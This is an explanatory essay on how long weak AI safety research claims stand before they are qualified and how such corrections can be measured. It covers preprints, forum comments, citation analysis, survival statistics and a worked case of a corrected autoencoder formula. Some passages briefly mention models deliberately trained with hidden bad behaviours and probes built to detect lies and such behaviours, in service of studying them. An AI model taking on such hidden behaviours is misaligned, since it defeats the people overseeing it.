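# How long weak AI safety claims stand before they are corrected, and how the corrections are made

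## What counts as a correction when results appear as preprints and posts

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers didn't intend. Some published results turn out to be wrong, or right but weaker than they first looked. In a medical journal, an editor would then publish a correction, and databases would attach it to the original article. Much safety research first appears without such an editor, as a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), on a company's research page, or as a post on a discussion forum. Corrections there take many forms and have no common label, so anyone who wants to measure how long they take first has to decide what to count.

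### Where results first appear

A full paper usually appears first on arXiv, the repository that physicist Paul Ginsparg set up in 1991. Working scientists briefly check that incoming papers suit the subject, but nobody referees them. Authors make changes by posting a new numbered version, and the old versions stay up because arXiv considers each one a permanent part of the scientific record, according to its help page *Submission Version Availability*. arXiv's moderators can force a correction, but in *Preprint Déjà Vu*, Ginsparg (2017) put moderator-induced retractions and corrections at under 0.1% of submissions and wrote that it is usually readers who notice faults. arXiv has no comment section, and its users have firmly opposed one, so readers cannot report a fault on the paper's own page.

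This does less damage in physics, where a preprint is normally a stage on the way to a journal. Ginsparg found that journals had published more than 80% of the high-energy physics papers posted between 2007 and 2014. Machine learning researchers have mostly dropped the journal stage. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives two reasons: the field moves too fast for journals, and safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon begrudge even the time it takes to write a paper.

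A good deal of work comes out as something less than a paper. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, compares the blog to a lab notebook for ideas too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper. Anthropic describes its Alignment Science Blog similarly. Its interpretability team also posts monthly notes, and in *Circuits Updates* (2025) it asks readers to treat them like a colleague's few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting. The company is both author and publisher of posts like these.

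Independent researchers and many people at the companies post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where readers can comment under each post. *An alignment journal*, an April 2026 plan for a peer-reviewed journal in the field, says that online publication is very fast and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny. But it calls the feedback on preprints, reports and forum posts "extremely uneven and illegible", with little expert review except of the most popular work. A later post, *The Alignment Journal*, announced eight senior editors and a plan to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

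Some of this work reaches a machine learning conference months after its first appearance. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count, found 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 that three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The count used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract. Safety's share reached 8.3% in 2026, but the count includes only nine papers on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely without trusting it, and five on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw.

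### What a journal adds

A journal's editor keeps some responsibility for an article after publication. If a credible complaint will take months to resolve, the Committee on Publication Ethics recommends that the editor issue an expression of concern in the meantime (its guidelines are summarised in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*). If the complaint holds up, the editor can publish a correction or retract the article.

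Indexes then record the correction. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's (NLM) catalogue of biomedical literature, links the faulty article and the notice to each other. Under NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, the article's record gains a line reading "Erratum in" or "Retraction in", and the notice's record links back. Retracted articles get a separate publication type, so readers can search for them. Since 1989, NLM has also linked articles to substantive published comments that dispute them.

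An arXiv preprint has a dated version history, which is more than many journals offer, but it has no editor and no separate correction notice that an index could link to. A company page or forum post can carry a warning at the top if its author adds one, but no service like PubMed passes that warning on to people who saw the result elsewhere. Conference papers are refereed, but the large conferences have no editorial board that could attach an erratum afterwards. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *Position*, where they proposed a conference track for critiques.

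### Some technical ideas

The disputed results mostly concern language models, which are programs trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chat assistants are language models with further training.

Inside the model, text becomes long lists of numbers, called activations, that pass through a stack of layers. A neuron is a unit in one of those layers that combines many incoming numbers into one outgoing number. Researchers often try to describe what a neuron responds to by collecting the passages of text that make its outgoing number large.

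An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. For each word, it computes a weight for each earlier word, then brings over a weighted mixture of what the model has stored at those positions. For instance, one head might help connect a pronoun with an earlier name.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on a model's activations. It learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries ("features") in a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable idea, whereas a single neuron often seemed to respond to several.

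A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum with a cut-off, that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations. Anthropic reported in 2024 that probes could detect when models deliberately trained to have a hidden bad behaviour were about to act on it. A probe that works shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

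### One invented claim, and what can happen to it

Suppose that on 3 March 2025 a research group posts a preprint on arXiv and a summary on LessWrong. The paper makes several claims, meaning specific statements of results. The main one is that a probe catches 96% of a chat model's lies on questions it has not seen before. Another is that probes work best on the model's middle layers. One claim can turn out to be wrong while the rest of the paper holds up, so it makes more sense to track claims than whole papers.

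A student elsewhere reruns the code and finds that nine in ten of the test questions also appear in the training data. Without the duplicates, the probe catches 78%. The student posts this in a comment under the LessWrong post. The comment is a qualification, which is a public statement by anyone that a claim is wrong, or is weaker or narrower than first stated. The route by which a qualification becomes public, here the comment section, is a correction channel.

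A note in which authors change a reported figure from 96% to 78% and leave the paper in place is an erratum. arXiv has no separate format for errata, so authors append the note or correct the text, and either way they create a new version. Unless they also describe the change, a reader would have to compare the two files to find it.

The authors might instead withdraw a paper they consider beyond repair. According to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal adds a new version that gives a reason and has no text to download. The earlier version stays readable, and its page gains a banner. The biology server bioRxiv goes further by stamping a "Withdrawn" watermark on the PDFs of all earlier versions and putting the word at the front of the title, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023).

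A retraction is a formal notice from a journal or publisher that readers should no longer rely on a paper. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from the American standards body NISO, defines the retraction notice as a publication separate from the article it concerns. The invented preprint has no publisher, so nobody can retract it in this sense. Researchers also use the word more loosely. For example, Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers and presented them as a dataset for studying retraction.

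### Five dates

Here is how the invented case might run if the authors keep the paper up and correct it.

| Event | Date in 2025 | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Publication: the preprint appears | 3 March | 0 |
| Private discovery: the student finds the duplicates and emails the authors | 14 April | 42 |
| First public qualification: the student comments on LessWrong | 2 June | 91 |
| Authors' acknowledgement: the lead author replies that the student is right | 20 June | 109 |
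| Notice on the original: a second arXiv version opens with a correction | 3 November | 245 |

The correction took six weeks, three months or eight months, depending on which event counts as the correction. The lag is usually measured as the 91 days from publication to the first public qualification, because anybody could in principle have known about the flaw from then on, and because outsiders can normally find the date. The 42 days to private discovery would better measure how hard the flaw was to spot, but that date is in somebody's private email. The 18 days between the comment and the authors' reply are more useful for judging the authors. A reader who found the preprint through a search engine and never saw the forum thread would have seen no change until day 245.

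In real cases, authors who find their own mistake may announce it in a new version, so that the last three dates fall on one day. If a co-author had noticed the duplicates before submission, private discovery would have come before publication and its lag would have been negative. The starting date can also be uncertain, because arXiv's date stamp records when the author submitted the paper, and a company post about the same result may have gone up earlier. The correction notice may appear on the LessWrong summary months before it appears on arXiv, or it may appear in only one of the two places.

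Some of the five events may never happen, so the analysis needs statistical methods that can handle waits that have not ended. It can also be unclear whether an event has happened, as with Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues report that one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, which is perhaps an acknowledgement by one author but not by both. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet, and the paper has nearly 14,000 citations.

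Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network during training) had looked good when compared with a badly tuned alternative. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper on the point and documented it only on Twitter. Such a post gives the first public qualification a date, but few people who use the result would come across it.

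### Four kinds of weakness

How easy it is to date a correction depends a lot on what was wrong. The simplest case is a bug, meaning any fault in the code, the data or the experimental set-up, such as the duplicated questions or the badly tuned rival. Someone can point to the fault, fix it and rerun the experiment to see whether the claim still holds.

A wrong proof or formula is about as definite, though the damage can be harder to trace. OpenAI's 2020 paper on learning to summarise from human feedback studied best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The paper gave an exact formula for how far this shifts the model's distribution of answers from the original, in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

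KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Later work showed that the right-hand side of the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose a model has two possible answers, equally likely. Choosing the best of 100 samples can at most make one answer almost certain, so the true divergence is about log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6. In the meantime, other studies had used the formula, including work on what happens when training optimizes too hard against a reward model. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no re-examination of whether or how the correct value would change those studies' results, so only the correction to the formula itself can be dated.

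Other results hold under the conditions where they were tested but fail elsewhere. The invented probe might catch 96% of one model's lies but do little better than chance on another's. A real dispute of this kind concerns "model collapse", the finding that generative models degrade when they train on the output of earlier models. Critics replied that the experiments trained each new model only on the previous generation's output, and that a more realistic mixture of real and synthetic data causes little or no degradation. The first experiments remain correct, but the range of conditions they apply to has narrowed. This narrowing can happen in several steps, each with its own date.

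An overstated interpretation is harder still. Here the numbers reproduce and the fault lies in what the authors took them to mean. Several neuroscience-inspired papers, beginning with one in *Nature* in 2018, reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position developed patterns like those in the mammalian brain, and took the patterns to emerge naturally from the task. Critics argued from 2022 onwards that the researchers' own design choices had put them there. Nobody disputed that the networks contained the patterns. (This is one side's telling. Schaeffer and colleagues include authors of the critiques on both brain-like patterns and model collapse, and they grant that their anecdotes probably have another side.)

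Such a case is hard to date, as a variant of the probe example shows. In this version there are no duplicates and the 96% is right, but the "lies" in the test were false statements that the model made because the instructions told it to. Two days after publication, a commenter asks whether that is really lying. In the autumn, another group shows that the probe also fires when the model writes fiction. The following year, the original authors publish a new paper that calls the "lie detector" a "falsehood probe" without mentioning the change of name. Any of these could count as the first public qualification, and they span more than a year. The authors may also say, truthfully, that a paragraph on limitations conceded the point from the start and that only the title went too far. When authors offer a note as lab-meeting remarks, it may not even be clear how strong the claim was to begin with.

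It is also hard to date when people privately discover that a claim is too strong, since they tend to accept a weaker reading gradually. The best method is probably to write down the exact sentence that was too strong and look for the earliest public statement that contradicts it. Two careful people might still choose different sentences, and so measure different lags between claim and correction for the same paper.

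## How the time to correction is measured

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long weak claims in AI safety, or machine learning more broadly, stand before someone qualifies them. Schaeffer and colleagues come close, but they rely on a handful of papers that later work refuted, which is too few to establish a typical lag. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, measured how often AI preprints on arXiv were updated, but not whether the updates corrected anything. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, dated 40 evaluations of generative AI to the day and found that the newest model tested was a median of 281 days old when an evaluation appeared, which is not a measure of the time to correction. Anyone who wants to measure the correction lag has to borrow methods from research on retractions and citations.

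### Critique timelines

A critique timeline is a dated history of every claim in a fixed sample. The researcher first writes down a rule for choosing claims, for example "the main claim of every interpretability paper that these three groups posted in 2024", and applies it before checking which claims were later challenged. For each claim, the researcher records the exact sentence and the date it first appeared. The researcher then searches for qualifications, acknowledgements and notices, records the date of each, and subtracts the claim's date to get the lag.

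arXiv's submission history gives the time of each version to the second, but it is harder to know why authors posted a new version. Tang and colleagues report that authors had updated around a third of AI preprints at least twice in 2019, and presumably most of those updates fixed typos, added experiments or matched the conference version. The reasons authors give for withdrawing papers may not help much either. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started from the withdrawn papers that Rao and colleagues had collected, and gives "This paper has been withdrawn due to some mistakes" as an example of a typical comment. The study kept 1,225 papers, selected for a clearly stated error that a reader could spot in the manuscript.

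Forum comments also have timestamps, but the researcher has to find them first. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cites LessWrong comments and Twitter/X threads as places outside the papers where useful information about interpretability results appears. One example is a public exchange about a sparse autoencoder paper, in which researchers defended some claims and cleared up misunderstandings. A search limited to arXiv would miss these discussions. The earliest qualification found therefore gives only an upper limit on the lag, because there may be an earlier one in a thread that nobody checked.

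*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* comes closest to a full worked model of how to measure time to correction. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) followed 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the revision histories of 900 articles. They measured time from the retraction or from when the citation was added to the article, whichever came later, because editors had nothing to fix before then. They counted a correction only if an editor removed the citation or put a visible warning in the main text, not just in the reference list. The correction also had to last, although it could disappear for up to three revisions.

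A program found the correction dates, and one of the authors checked all 103 added warnings and a random 100 of the 464 removals by hand. The program had picked the right revision for 87% of the warnings and 94% of the removals. Most of its errors occurred where editors had reworded a warning or later switched from a warning to removal. The team also left out 83 cases in which editors had acted before the official retraction, since these would have had negative lags. That is defensible, but it excludes what were in a sense the quickest corrections.

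A study of preprints would need similar rules, for example on whether a note on the LessWrong summary counts as a notice on the original if the arXiv paper is unchanged, and on how to treat a critical comment that its writer later deletes.

### Citation-context analysis

A timeline can show that someone criticised a claim in June, but not whether other researchers took any notice. For that, one can look at how later papers talk about the claim. The researcher collects every sentence that cites the original paper and sets aside those that are about some other claim in it. The remaining sentences get one of three labels, according to whether they accept the claim, dispute it or merely mention it. Sorting them by date then gives a disputing share for each quarter or year:

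disputing share = disputing sentences / all sentences that cite the claim

If the share rises after a critique appears, the critique probably had some effect. In AI, citing sentences start to appear early. Tang and colleagues found that preprints in 2019 got their first citation after about 0.2 years, or ten weeks.

Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched 145 million citing sentences from Elsevier journals for signs of disagreement. They chose 13 signal terms, such as "controversy", "contradict" and "no consensus", and searched for each one alone and within four words of terms like "results" or "theory", which made 65 queries. For nearly every query, two coders independently judged whether each of 50 returned sentences expressed a scientific disagreement. A sentence about "conflict management", for example, did not count.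 The coders agreed 85.5% of the time. The team kept the 23 queries for which both coders had accepted at least 80% of the sentences, and these matched 0.31% of all citing sentences.

In mathematics and computer science, Lamers and colleagues found disagreement in only 0.06% of citing sentences. At that rate, a keyword search would find an average of 0.3 disputing sentences for a safety paper with 500 citing sentences, so it is of little use for following a single claim. The true rate is surely higher, because the team preferred missing disputes to including false ones. They also found that disagreement rises steadily with the age of the cited paper in mathematics and computer science, but falls in the social sciences. A rise in the share of disputing sentences for a machine learning claim could therefore be ordinary ageing, which can be checked by comparison with uncriticised papers of the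 same age.

### How well people and programs agree on the labels

Language models can label sentences that contain no tell-tale word. Researchers usually test them against people and report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of sentences on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means the labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they agree on every sentence.

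Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, had three people label 90 citing sentences from language-technology papers as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. Their main model matched the majority label on 73% of the sentences. The three labels were about equally common, so chance would give roughly a third, and the kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.60. A second model matched the majority on 60%, with a kappa of 0.39. The two models' labels for nearly 58,000 sentences agreed with a kappa of 0.52. The models seldom confused support with contrast, and 92% of their disagreements involved the "mentioning" label. This matters little for the paper's findings, which don't depend on that label. It would be a bigger problem for a study of corrections, which has to determine whether a mildly worded sentence disputes the claim or only mentions it.

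People don't agree perfectly either. For *MUSES* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 citations by the cited work's role in the new paper, and reached a kappa of 0.78 on broad categories and 0.72 on finer ones. Programs also do worse with finer labels. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models small enough to run on a desktop computer, and scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are right) with recall (the share of true items found). The best F1 from prompting alone was about 78 out of 100 on a dataset with three labels and about 65 on one with six. Fogelson, Thompson and Trišović (2025) report "striking" disagreement between models and approaches. Newer models may well do better.

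All of this matters more because disputes are rare. Suppose that 1,000 sentences cite a claim and 10 of them dispute it. A program that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 will flag about 58 sentences. The share of disputing sentences then appears to be about 6% instead of 1%, and a doubling to 2% would barely change the measured share. For one claim with a few hundred citing sentences, it seems better to have people read every sentence the program flags and a sample of those it doesn't.

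The wording of citing sentences may also be changing. Liu and colleagues removed citing sentences from 1,746 papers and had six language models write replacements. Of the original sentences, 19% were contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% of the replacements. When the original was contrasting, the replacement was too about half the time at best. Nobody knows how far this carries over to papers that people write with a model's help. If it does, the share of citing sentences that dispute a claim could fall over the years even if researchers' opinion of the claim stayed the same.

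### Disagreement over what counts as a qualification

Some apparent labelling errors are disagreements about what the labels mean. scite is a commercial citation index that labels citations as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. Three librarians, Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), checked its labels in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, using systematic reviews that cited retracted pharmacy papers. Of the 98 citations that scite had classified, it labelled 2 as supporting, 96 as mentioning and none as contrasting. The librarians labelled 42 as supporting, 39 as mentioning and 17 as contrasting. scite was missing another 97 citations altogether and had left 118 unclassified because it lacked the full text.

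Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Bakker et al*, answered that the librarians had tested scite against a definition it doesn't use. (All four work for the company that owns scite and hold shares in it.) Bakker and colleagues had called a citation contrasting if the review said the paper was retracted or raised concerns about it. scite calls a citation contrasting only if the citing paper gives evidence or argument against the claim. Rife and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls the 1998 article linking vaccination to autism "now-discredited", which scite labels as mentioning because the sentence adds no new evidence.

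Both definitions are reasonable, but the librarians' definition of "contrasting" is better for studying corrections, because a reader who sees the words "now-discredited" learns that the claim has been challenged, even if the sentence doesn't prove it wrong. scite's definition would be better for finding when contrary evidence first appeared.

The choice of what to count greatly affects the results. Liu and colleagues count a citation as contrasting even if it only names a rival method that the new paper improves on, which helps explain why they get 19%. scite's makers report an average of 0.8%, and Lamers and colleagues found 0.06% in mathematics and computer science. These three figures don't measure the same thing, and the studies also differ in their texts and methods.

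Lamers and colleagues also count sentences that report a controversy without taking a side. They would count "There remains controversy over whether probes detect lies" as a dispute, though someone who writes that isn't quite calling any particular claim wrong or too strong. Claims can also go out of date. Iacono points out that a score reported for GPT-4o in September 2024 remains true of that model at that date, whereas "large language models achieve 68%" can stop being true when a new model comes out. If a later paper reports 90% for a newer model, one coder might call that a qualification of the general claim, and another might say that nothing was wrong with the original experiment.

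No definition will settle every such case, but a study can have two people code each claim separately. It can also publish two dates for each claim, the date of the first explicit statement that it is wrong or too strong and the date of the first statement that a generous reader could take that way. If the two dates give very different median lags, the study should report the difference.

### Waits that have not ended

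Some claims will still be unqualified when the study ends. In a hypothetical example with eight claims, critics qualify five, after 1, 3, 4, 11 and 12 months. The other three are still unqualified at the end of the study, after 6, 18 and 30 months in public. The median of the five known lags is 4 months, but this leaves out the other three claims, two of which have already lasted longer than any of the five.

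Statisticians call the three unfinished waits censored, meaning that the researcher knows only that the lag is longer than the time observed. The Kaplan–Meier estimator makes use of a censored wait for as long as it lasts. It gives the estimated survival *S*(*t*), which here means the probability that a claim is still unqualified *t* months after publication:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all months *t*ᵢ up to *t* in which someone qualified a claim

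Here *d*ᵢ is the number of claims that critics qualify in month *t*ᵢ, and *n*ᵢ is the number still unqualified and under observation just before that month.

| Month | Unqualified and under observation | Newly qualified | Fraction remaining | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.625 |
| 11 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.469 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.313 |

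The claim last observed at 6 months counts in the first three rows and then drops out, so only four claims remain at month 11. The median lag is the first time at which estimated survival is 0.5 or less, which is 11 months here. That is nearly three times the figure from the corrected claims alone, but eight claims are far too few for a firm answer. The estimated survival of 0.469 at month 11 has a standard error of about 0.19 by Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate this uncertainty.

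Shi and colleagues used the same estimator on 762 Wikipedia citations, 484 of which editors had corrected. The median time to correction was 1,344 days. By field, the median ranged from 228 days for papers in the physical sciences to 2,720 days for those in the life sciences, so a single figure for all of science would have hidden large differences between fields.

The estimator assumes that censored claims are as likely to be corrected later as claims that the researcher can follow for longer. In the example, a claim published six months before the study ended should be as likely to be criticized in its eleventh month as the older claims were in theirs. This assumption could easily fail in AI safety. If new tools let people check papers much faster in 2026 than in 2023, relying on the older claims will make the newer ones look slower to correct than they are.

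Comparing arXiv papers that received a critical comment on LessWrong with papers that didn't is a biased test of whether comments speed up revision. A paper has to stay unrevised long enough to attract a comment before it can join the first group, which makes comments look as if they slow revision down. Shi and colleagues faced this problem with a program that flags retracted papers on Wikipedia. They split each history at the moment of the flag and counted the earlier part as unflagged.

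### Which claims get into the sample

Survival analysis can handle claims that nobody has qualified yet, but only if they are in the sample. Most studies of retraction times start from a list of retracted papers, so they leave out papers that have not been retracted yet. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) used papers published between 1980 and 2014, found a median delay of two years before retraction, and concluded that delays had become much shorter. If the papers are grouped by year of publication, delays would appear to shorten even if journals had always retracted papers at the same pace. A paper from 2012 would be included only if it was retracted within about two years, while a paper from 1985 could be included after a delay of almost thirty.

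Journals took up to 30 years to retract the papers in the data behind *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (2023), though they retracted 90% of them within ten. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) ranks publishers by their median time to retraction. Such a ranking can be misleading, because a publisher that goes back through its old volumes and retracts the faulty papers will look slower than one that leaves them alone.

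A list of AI safety claims that people already know to be weak would have the same defect. It would probably also include too many famous papers, which attract the most scrutiny, and so underestimate the time to correction for ordinary papers that hardly anyone checks. Citations don't reveal the missing cases either, because authors often cite discredited work approvingly. Bakker and colleagues coded 98 citations, and 42 of them did this.

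The alternative is to sample all claims, sound and weak alike, but sound claims never need correcting. Leaving aside critics who are themselves mistaken, the survival curve is then a mixture:

*S*(*t*) = π + (1 − π) × *W*(*t*)

where π is the share of claims that are sound and *W*(*t*) is the share of the weak ones that are still unqualified at time *t*. Suppose the curve stands at 0.85 after a year. Perhaps 70% of the claims are sound and critics have caught half of the weak ones. Or perhaps only 40% are sound and critics have caught a quarter of the weak ones. Both give exactly 0.85, although in the second case the field has three times as many uncaught weak claims. Waiting longer helps only up to a point. Even if the curve levels off, the level part contains both the sound claims and the weak ones that nobody will ever catch.

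Separating the two requires identifying weak claims without relying on critics to have noticed them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) took a similar approach, using an AI checker to read 2,500 papers from two machine learning conferences and a journal. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them, and at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36%, depending on the venue. But its categories of mistakes were formulas, text, tables and figures, and cross-references, all of which are visible on the page. It would miss a bug in unpublished code and might miss an overstated interpretation.

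Rerunning the experiments behind a random sample of claims would find more failed claims but take much more work. The researcher could then look up when, if ever, somebody first publicly qualified each claim that failed. Failed claims that nobody had yet qualified would enter the Kaplan–Meier estimate as censored waits, whereas a list of known corrections always omits them.

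## Comments and critique posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

If researchers have posted about their safety paper on LessWrong, a reader who finds a mistake can point it out there within minutes, without an editor's approval. The researchers are probably watching the page. How many other people notice the comment depends on the site's voting and sorting, and on whether the researchers reply.

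### Who can comment and what readers see

Opening a LessWrong account takes under 30 seconds, according to the site's FAQ, and account holders can comment and vote. On the Alignment Forum, only 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review, according to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*. Anyone else could submit a comment and expect a decision within three days. The comment appeared on LessWrong immediately and stayed there even if the Alignment Forum rejected it. Members could also promote a LessWrong comment to the Alignment Forum. So the review doesn't delay the first public qualification of a claim, but someone who reads only the Alignment Forum may see it days late or never.

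Posts and comments on both sites have a karma score, which is the sum of readers' votes, with votes from high-karma users counting for more. LessWrong asks people to vote for what they want to see more of, which can differ from what they think is correct. The Alignment Forum shows the highest-scoring comments first, so a critical comment written a month after the post starts near the bottom and has fewer readers left to vote it up.

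Since about 2022, LessWrong users have also been able to vote on whether they agree with a comment. The EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement, copied the feature. According to the EA Forum, these votes don't affect karma, sorting or visibility. If fifty readers vote that they agree with a criticism but don't also upvote it, their votes don't move it up the page.

LessWrong ranks posts on its home page by a formula that balances karma against age, so a critique written as a separate post soon drops out of sight if it gets few votes at first. Another feed on the home page lists the newest comments by time alone, so even a comment on a two-year-old post appears there at least briefly. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025, but a critique post reaches them only if the moderators pick it too.

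When a post links to an earlier one, the earlier post's page lists the newer post under "Mentioned in". This is the forums' closest equivalent to PubMed's links between an article and its correction. The list shows the newer post's title and score, but not whether it disputes the earlier post or just cites it. Critiques on arXiv or Twitter aren't listed.

Authors can edit their posts at any time, so a correction can appear in the original post the same day. Some authors keep a dated log of edits at the bottom, while others change the text without noting the change.

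### The annual Review

Most votes come in a post's first days, before anyone has tried to build on it. LessWrong's annual Review has users reassess posts later, which the site compares to peer review and justifies by saying that hype takes time to fade and flaws to surface. For two months each winter, users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write reviews and vote on which were most valuable. The site then features the top fifty or so prominently.

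LessWrong announced the review of 2024 posts on 1 December 2025, when those posts were 11 to 23 months old. This is far too slow for reporting a bug, but it may suit an overstated interpretation, which people tend to recognize gradually. The Review is a poor way to find weak posts, though, because users nominate what they found valuable and are unlikely to nominate or review a forgotten post with a wrong claim.

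### A wrong formula in the gated autoencoder paper

On 25 April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) on the Alignment Forum. The paper proposed a fix for shrinkage, a fault in sparse autoencoders. The usual training method penalises an autoencoder for the total size of its features. This keeps most features at zero, as intended, but it also makes the others too small, so the rebuilt activations are too small as well. The gated version decides which features are on separately from estimating how large they are, and applies the penalty only to the decision.

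To show that this worked, the team needed a measure of shrinkage. Write x for a list of activations, x̂ for the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, ‖x‖² for the sum of the squares of its entries, and E for an average over many inputs. The paper defined the relative reconstruction bias, γ, as the number *g* that minimises

E[‖x̂ − *g*x‖²]

A γ of 1 would mean no shrinkage, and a lower γ would mean the reconstructions were too small. The paper then gave a formula for computing γ.

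Sam Marks, whose own work on sparse autoencoders the paper cited, replied that the formula didn't follow from the definition. Expanding the square gives

E[‖x̂‖²] − 2*g* E[x̂·x] + *g*² E[‖x‖²]

where x̂·x means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is a quadratic in *g*, and its slope is zero at the minimum, so

γ = E[x̂·x] / E[‖x‖²]

Marks also gave a counterexample that needs no calculus. If x is the single number 1 and x̂ is ½, then γ should be ½, but the paper's formula gave 1/√3, or about 0.58.

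Arthur Conmy, one of the lead authors, agreed at once and promised to update the paper. He also pointed out that Marks's correction used the average of a ratio where it should have used a ratio of averages.

Marks then noticed that, under the printed definition, almost any imperfect autoencoder should seem to shrink its inputs, yet the paper's graph showed gated autoencoders with a γ of about 1. For example, if x is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.4), the formula above gives γ = 0.8. But no rescaling would bring this reconstruction closer to x, because the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction.

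Senthooran Rajamanoharan, the paper's first author, explained that the printed definition was itself a slip. The team had meant to ask how much the reconstruction should be rescaled to fit the activations, which is the *g* that minimises E[‖x̂/*g* − x‖²]. The same method as before gives

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂·x]

For the reconstruction (0.8, 0.4) this is 0.8/0.8, or exactly 1, which is what a measure of shrinkage alone should give.

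The published formula had gone wrong in a further step. After the best rescaling, the remaining error is E[‖x‖²] − E[‖x̂‖²]/γ². Rajamanoharan said he had confused this with the error before any rescaling, E[‖x̂ − x‖²]. Making that substitution gives

γ = √( E[‖x̂‖²] / (E[‖x‖²] − E[‖x̂ − x‖²]) )

which comes to 1/√3 in Marks's example, just as he had found. When γ is 1 no rescaling is needed, so the two errors are equal and the mistake has no effect. If x is 1 and x̂ is 0.9, the wrong formula gives 0.905. This is probably why nobody on the team had noticed.

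Rohin Shah, another author, had said that the team would check everything the next day. Rajamanoharan then posted corrected equations and a redrawn graph, which he expected to put on arXiv the following week. The conclusion did not change. In a separate reply, Conmy linked to the second arXiv version and said it was due within hours. If Marks commented within a day or two of the post, when most comments on a new paper arrive, the new version came out around the start of May and the correction took about a week.

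Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed the arXiv paper, which now gives γ as E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂·x]. This equals ½ in Marks's example. They explain the derivation in a footnote but don't mention that the formula was wrong in an earlier version.

Another objection in the thread led to a less clear-cut qualification. The paper scored autoencoders by how much of a language model's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 0% meant the model did no better than when the activations were replaced with zeros. Leo Gao, who was working on similar methods at OpenAI, objected that using zeros damages a model so badly that a high score is easy to get. For instance, if a model's loss (its average prediction error) is 3 normally, 13 with zeros and 4 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder "recovers" 90%, although a loss of 4 might be typical of a much weaker model.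 Neel Nanda, a senior author, agreed that the baseline was "pretty sketchy", but pointed out that both kinds of autoencoder were scored on the same scale, so the comparison between them still held. Conmy said the updated paper would include the raw losses.

Marks was wrong on other points. He questioned a term in the training procedure until Shah explained that part of the network would learn nothing useful without it. He also doubted that the method would disrupt a technique for estimating the effect of each feature, but withdrew the objection after Nanda replied. Counting critical comments as qualifications without reading the replies would make a paper whose authors answer well look worse than one that nobody discussed.

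The page has 32 comments. Marks pointed out the wrong formula in a reply to his own opening comment, which praised the paper's writing and had the highest score in the thread, 12 points. The correction therefore appears near the top of the page, perhaps more because readers liked the praise than because they valued the correction.

### The skip-trigram dispute

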